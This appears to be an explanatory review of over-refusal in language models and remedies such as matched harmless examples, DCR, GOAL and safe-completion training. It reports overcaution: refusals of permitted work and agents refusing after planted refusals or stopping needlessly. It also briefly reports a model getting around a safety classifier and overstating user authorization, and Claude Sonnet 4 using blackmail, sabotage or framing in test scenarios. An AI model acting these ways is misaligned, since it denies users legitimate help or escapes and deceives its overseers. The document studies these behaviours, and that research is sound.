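This is the hot stove effect again, but it is serious only when the model almost always refuses. The model can learn a lot from a single helpful answer. If helpful answers score 1 and refusals score 0, one helpful answer among 16 responses scores 0.94 above the average, while each refusal scores 0.06 below it.

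The scoring rule can also remove the evidence that a refusal was a mistake. A rule that checks only whether an answer is harmful gives every refusal full marks, so refusing is like pressing an escape button that carries no penalty.

Before reinforcement learning, the model that Xue and colleagues studied answered about 83 percent of the hard cases from OR-Bench, so a lack of helpful answers to learn from probably did not start its over-refusal. After training, it answered only 1.5 percent. At that rate, 16 tries at a request would include at least one helpful answer about 21 percent of the time if all requests were equally likely to get one. Some requests were probably much less likely than that, and for those the lack of helpful answers could help keep the refusals going.

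### Agents that use tools

Language models increasingly work as agents that run programs, edit files and use websites. A refusal early in a long session stays in the text that the model reads before each later step, so it might encourage more refusals. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) tested this by placing examples of refusals in the agent's history and then giving it legitimate tasks. The table shows the percentage of those tasks that some of the models refused.

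| Model | No earlier refusals | 3 earlier refusals | 20 earlier refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 5.4 | 14.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.6 | 8.2 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0 | 2.1 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Gemma4-4B | 15.7 | 19.1 | 20.8 |

The effect was large in the Llama models and almost absent in one of the Qwen models. Gemma4-4B refused many tasks even without earlier refusals. The experimenters planted the refusals, so the results don't show how often an agent would start a run of refusals by itself. The models may also just be continuing a pattern in the text, the kind of alternative explanation Schulz and Scheuber want researchers to rule out. Nothing in the network has changed, so a new session without those refusals should remove the effect.

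Anthropic's tests of coding agents show a trade-off between caution and helpfulness in security work. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with legitimate and dual-use security tasks and refused malicious requests least often.

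Counting refused tasks misses other kinds of overcaution, such as an agent asking permission before opening each file or stopping halfway through a safe job. A test could count these interruptions in tasks where every step is known to be safe, but it would also need tasks where the agent should stop. While monitoring its own use of Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, Anthropic found rare cases where the model worked around a safety classifier or a broken permission check to finish a job, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized.

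## Narrowing a language model's refusals

Giving harmful requests less weight in safety training can make a model refuse less. Chen and colleagues halved that weight for Llama 2. Its refusals of hard harmless requests from OR-Bench fell only from 34.0 to 31.4 percent, while its unsafe responses to a set of 516 harmful requests rose from 11 to 63. To narrow refusal rather than weaken it, a remedy has to reduce refusals of harmless requests without adding many unsafe responses.

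### Harmless near-copies of harmful requests

Developers usually mix harmless requests into safety training so that the model also practises helpful answers. Xue and colleagues suspected that general requests are too unlike the harmful ones to prevent over-refusal. They replaced about 22,000 general requests with 248 harmless near-copies of the harmful requests in the training set. Each near-copy, such as the question about getting into a filing cabinet legally, came with a helpful answer.

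Suppose the harmful examples are all requests about stealing that begin with "Explain the steps to", while the general ones ask for poems and summaries. A model can get every example right by refusing anything that begins with those words. If the training set also contains harmless requests with the same opening, that rule fails, and the model has to use the part about stealing. This is discrimination training, with the harmless requests in place of the harmless dachshunds.

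The table shows percentages for three of the four set-ups that Xue and colleagues tried.

| Model and method | Harmless examples | Hard OR-Bench cases refused | Everyday questions refused | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, supervised | before training | 16.8 | 5.0 | 85.7 |
| | general | 99.9 | 57.2 | 1.4 |
| | matched | 59.2 | 21.1 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, supervised | before training | 10.4 | 3.3 | 90.7 |
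| | general | 99.6 | 43.3 | 0.5 |
| | matched | 51.6 | 15.0 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3, reinforcement learning | general | 98.5 | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| | matched | 57.1 | 4.4 | 25.3 |

With supervised training, the matched examples also cut Llama 3's refusals of school mathematics from 95.8 percent to 1.0 percent. Oddly, near-copies of burglary questions reduced these refusals more than 22,000 general instructions did, perhaps because the general set did not stop the model from treating almost any question as a cue for refusal.

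The matched examples also weakened protection against harmful requests. Llama 3 with supervised training would refuse about 41 fewer of every 100 hard harmless requests, but it would fail on between six and seven more of every 100 harmful ones. If the two kinds of request were equally common, this trade-off would be worthwhile as long as a failure did less than about six times as much damage as a needless refusal. If the harmless kind were 100 times as common, the limit would be about 600 times as much damage. Under reinforcement learning, protection fell further, by 17 points. Some of these failures may be harmless, because any response without a stock refusal phrase counted as a failure.

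Refusals mostly rose after training with Xue and colleagues' method, although the researchers write that it brings refusals below the starting level. Supervised Llama 3 refused 16.8 percent of the hard cases before training and 59.2 percent afterwards. Across four set-ups and five tests of harmless requests, refusals fell below the starting level in only two of 20 comparisons. One of these was a drop from 5.0 to 4.4 percent on everyday questions, probably a difference of one question. The matched examples prevented much, but not all, of the over-refusal that safety training would otherwise have added.

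The near-copies have to match the original requests very closely. When Xue and colleagues used versions that could drop one detail of the original, supervised Llama 3 refused 54.6 percent of everyday questions, compared with 21.1 percent with the closer copies. That was almost as many as with the general instructions. Failures on harmful requests fell from 8.0 to 3.5 percent. Both sets of copies came from the same requests, so the comparison is good evidence that the closeness of the match matters, not just the number or style of the examples.

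### Separating the two kinds of request first

Lu and colleagues train a model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that sound harmful before they train it to refuse. Their method, DCR (Discernment via Contrastive Refinement), uses 500 harmful requests and 250 of these harmless lookalikes. It compares the model's internal activity at a middle layer for pairs of requests. Training makes this activity more similar for pairs of the same kind and less similar for mixed pairs, with a stronger push for mixed pairs that the model still represents as similar. The layers after that one stay fixed. Ordinary safety training follows, with 20,000 general examples and 1,000 refusals. This order matches the experiment in which people practiced telling figures apart before they learned which triangles led to a shock.

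The method aims to reduce the similarity that makes refusal spread from one request to another. Suppose this similarity is 0.8. Training that raises the chance of refusing a harmful request by 10 percentage points then raises the chance of refusing a lookalike by 8. If the first stage lowers the similarity to 0.2, the same training raises the chance of refusing the lookalike by only 2 points.

Lu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the similarity has an upper bound set by how alike the two requests are at the chosen layer. Lowering this bound does not guarantee that the similarity itself falls. The measured similarity did fall substantially, but the lookalikes used for training and for this measurement all came from XSTest.

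The next table therefore leaves out XSTest and uses OR-Bench and PHTest, another set of machine-written harmless requests. For "Added examples", Lu and colleagues put the XSTest lookalikes and helpful answers to them into ordinary safety training instead of using them in a separate stage. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Training | OR-Bench refused | PHTest refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
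|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ordinary | 28 | 25 | 28 |
| | added examples | 31 | 25 | 23 |
| | DCR | 17 | 14 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ordinary | 66 | 20 | 5 |
| | added examples | 47 | 17 | 5 |
| | DCR | 29 | 9 | 6 |
| Llama-3-8B | ordinary | 41 | 15 | 7 |
| | added examples | 41 | 15 | 9 |
| | DCR | 15 | 10 | 9 |

DCR reduced refusals on both tests in every model, and unsafe answers rose by at most two points. Adding the same lookalikes to ordinary training helped much less. A rival method, which edits the model's internal activity while it runs, matched DCR's refusal rate on OR-Bench for Qwen2.5-7B. But when another language model compared the quality of each method's answers with those of the ordinary version, the rival won 36 percent of the time and DCR won 46 percent.

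A drawback of DCR is that its first stage does not explicitly protect the model's knowledge. Llama-3-8B's score fell from 56 to 51 percent on one set of science questions and from 45 to 39 percent on another.

### Taking the refusal out of an update

Chen and colleagues' method, GOAL, trains a model on harmful, ordinary and borderline requests together but changes only the updates from borderline requests. Updates from harmful requests share a few directions, called the refusal directions. GOAL takes each update that would teach a helpful answer to a borderline request and removes the part that lies along these directions.

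The earlier example of a network with two adjustable numbers shows the effect. The first number is the refusal direction. For the question about killing a Python process, the update toward a helpful answer is (0.1, 0.5) and the update toward a refusal is (0.8, 0.3). The projection sets the first part of the helpful update to zero:

(0.1, 0.5) − (0.1, 0) = (0, 0.5)

An update changes the refusal preference margin by the step size times its match with the difference between the refusal and helpful updates, which is (0.7, −0.2). With a step size of 0.1, the helpful update changes the margin by

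before projection: 0.1 × (0.1 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.2) = −0.003

after projection: 0.1 × (0 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.2) = −0.010

An average harmful update raises this margin by 0.068. Cancelling that increase would take 23 unprojected updates from the Python question but only 7 projected ones. The projected update still raises the log probability of the helpful answer by 0.025, compared with 0.026 for the unprojected update.

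The projection helps here because the helpful update contained a small step toward refusal. If that update had been (−0.3, 0.5), its first part would have been a step away from refusal, and removing it would shrink the fall in the margin from 0.043 to 0.010. Chen and colleagues checked how often the first case occurs in three real models, using borderline requests kept out of training. It occurred for 70 to 76 percent of the requests. By the same arithmetic, the projection is counterproductive for the rest, at least to a first approximation.

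A real network has far more than two adjustable numbers, so GOAL finds the ten strongest directions in the updates from 200 harmful requests and removes them. It also pushes the network's internal representations of harmful and borderline requests apart, much as DCR does.

Chen and colleagues have evidence that the second step is needed. They couldn't tell from two-dimensional plots of Llama 2 whether the two kinds of request really overlap in deeper layers, so they also trained a simple classifier on the network's full internal activity. The distinction fades in deeper layers but does not disappear. Given one request of each kind, the classifier would pick out the harmful one about 86 percent of the time at layer 13 and 68 percent at layer 29, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

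The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which had already had safety training. The training data for every trained version included borderline requests from OR-Bench and two other collections but none from OKTest, so OKTest is a better check on whether the change carries over to new requests.

| Version | Hard OR-Bench cases refused | OKTest refused | Unsafe responses to 516 harmful requests |
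|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 73.5% | 24.0% | 1 |
| Ordinary training | 34.0% | 7.7% | 11 |
| DCR | 27.0% | 8.0% | 18 |
| Projection only | 28.1% | 6.0% | 10 |
| GOAL | 23.0% | 3.0% | 7 |

Ordinary training on the same 500 examples produced about 40 of the 50 points of improvement on OR-Bench. GOAL added another 11 and lost slightly less protection than ordinary training did. The full method beat ordinary training on both tests of harmless requests in all three main models.

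DCR looks less impressive here than in Lu and colleagues' own tests. That may be because Chen and colleagues applied it to models that already refused, whereas Lu and colleagues designed it for use before any safety training.

A reply can be unhelpful even if it isn't a refusal, so three master's students rated replies to 200 borderline requests without knowing which method had produced them. They judged that GOAL refused 10.0 percent of the requests, compared with 21.5 percent for ordinary training. They rated 76.0 percent of GOAL's replies as both helpful and correct, compared with 66.5 percent for ordinary training. About 14 percent of GOAL's replies were not refusals but were not both helpful and correct either.

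The gains were much smaller on Qwen3-8B, a newer model that refused only 15.6 percent of the hard cases to begin with. GOAL reduced this to 13.9 percent and ordinary training to 14.0.

### The most helpful safe answer

Some requests call for a response between refusal and full compliance. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two versions of a technical question about setting off a firework charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the neutrally worded version but refused the slightly more suspicious one, although both asked for the same information. Its training had taught it to judge the user's apparent intent, which is a poor guide when an honest technician and a bomb-maker might ask the same question.

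Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the answer instead. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, general guidance that leaves out dangerous details, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement learning that follows, graders score each response from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety, and the program multiplies the scores:

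reward = helpfulness × safety

These invented scores for the firework question show how the rule works.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General guidance | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Guidance with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

The bare refusal receives a low reward here, and for a plainly harmless question it would receive a much lower reward than a full answer. The last row shows a weakness of the rule. Yuan and colleagues want the model to be as helpful as possible while keeping strictly to the safety policy, but multiplying the two scores lets extra helpfulness make up for a small violation. How often this happens depends on how heavily the safety grader penalizes small violations.

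To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that were meant to differ only in their safety training. They ran both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses per prompt. The model trained on safe completions was safer on dual-use requests, those with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Its remaining failures were less severe, and it was more helpful. A comparison of o3 with GPT-5 gave similar results, though those models differ in many other ways.

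These results cannot be converted directly into a refusal rate, because graders scored helpfulness on a four-point scale and the average covers only safe responses. Excluding unsafe responses can exaggerate the gain on dual-use requests. If a refusal-trained model refuses half of these requests and gives full but unsafe answers to the other half, its average includes only the unhelpful refusals. The exaggeration should be small for clearly harmless requests, since few answers to them are unsafe.

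OpenAI also changed its rules. Under the earlier policy, the model refused any prompt that came too close to a request for advice on wrongdoing. Under the new policy, the test is whether the response would make a harmful act materially easier, so a broad overview of how thieves steal cars is now acceptable. Some of the apparent improvement in the model's judgment may therefore come from the more permissive rule.

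The method also doesn't always reduce refusals. GPT-5 declined to give the firework calculations that o3 had supplied, and instead offered safety standards and a checklist of questions for the manufacturer, so a licensed technician would get less help from it than from o3. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a more conservative change, in which the model still refuses the same requests but adds explanations and alternatives. That would make needless refusals less of a nuisance.

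### Giving the model reasons

The methods above teach a model what to do, but Anthropic also tries to teach its Claude models why. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude, and the company uses it in training. A model that has learned why it should not help someone commit violence might see that the reason does not apply to killing a Python process.

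The best evidence that reasons help comes from a study of harmful behavior rather than refusals. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 resorted to blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime an average of 22 percent of the time in fictional situations where doing so could advance a goal. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar situations lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When the assistant in the examples also discussed the ethics of its choice, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

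In another training set, which resembled the test less, users asked for advice about their own dilemmas and the assistant gave carefully reasoned answers. This set worked as well as the largest set of near-copies of the test, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The result depended heavily on the quality of the answers. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent.

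None of this shows that training on reasons reduces over-refusal. In these tests the right choice is always to avoid the harmful act, so a model that had simply become more cautious would also do well. A direct test would train one copy of a model on helpful answers to borderline requests and another on the same answers with reasons, then test both on new borderline requests and on harmful ones.

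Anthropic's recent models refuse very few clearly harmless requests, but the company changed many parts of its training at about the same time, so no one can tell from the low refusal rates how much the constitution contributed.

### Whether the changes last

Developers rarely stop training a model after one round, so a narrowed refusal has to persist through later training. DCR passes a limited test of this, since its benefit remains after the ordinary safety training that follows the contrastive stage. The main tests of matched examples and GOAL include no further training after the safety training. It would be fairly easy to train those models further on unrelated data, such as customer-service conversations, and measure both kinds of refusal again.

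Kutasov and colleagues followed their models through later reinforcement learning. The improvements lasted, and behaviour kept improving. But they measured harmful acts, so this is evidence that useful restraint can last, not that needless refusals won't return.

Later training can also remove refusals that people need. Xue and colleagues started from an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, whose refusals had been removed on purpose, and it failed to refuse 85.7 percent of the requests in one harmful set. Training a model to reason better is closer to harmless fine-tuning, but *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites recent studies in which better reasoning came with much weaker safety. In the paper's own tests, six reasoning models each failed to refuse between 26 and 67 percent of 313 requests that broke usage policies.

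In three of those models, the loss appeared only when the model reasoned step by step before answering. With that reasoning switched off, the models were much safer, so the earlier safety training seems to have survived but to have had less influence on the answer. This comparison can't show how much of the weakness reasoning training caused, because it doesn't include the models as they were before that training. Teaching the models to decide whether to refuse before they started reasoning lowered the failure rate to between 3 and 7 percent.

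There is less evidence about new languages. GOAL (Chen et al.) acknowledges that its tests are mostly in English and that larger and multilingual models need separate study. Anthropic's refusal rates cover seven languages, but they were measured on finished models, so they can't show whether any one remedy carries over from English.

The tests of matched examples, DCR and GOAL use single requests, so they don't show how these methods work in long conversations. Some models refuse legitimate tasks more often after earlier refusals in the same session, and a model with narrowed refusals might do the same after one mistaken refusal. Repeating the experiment with planted refusals before and after applying each method would show whether it does.

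There is direct evidence that good behaviour an agent learns in one setting can fail to appear in another. Nearly all of the training that taught Claude 4 to avoid harm was conversations without tools, and Kutasov and colleagues conclude that it did not prepare the models well enough for tasks in which they could act. They think a model falls back, where safety training leaves such a gap, on the text it was first trained on, which includes many stories about AI systems that behave badly. This is a little like the renewal of fear in a new room. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

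Adding tool descriptions to the training conversations substantially reduced harmful acts, even though the tools were of no use for the user's request. The advice about users' dilemmas also carried over to agent tasks, although it included no tools. In both cases the model learned to hold back from harmful acts, and it is an open question whether learning that an act is acceptable carries over too. For example, a model that has learned to explain how to kill a Python process might still refuse to kill one when working as an agent on someone's computer.
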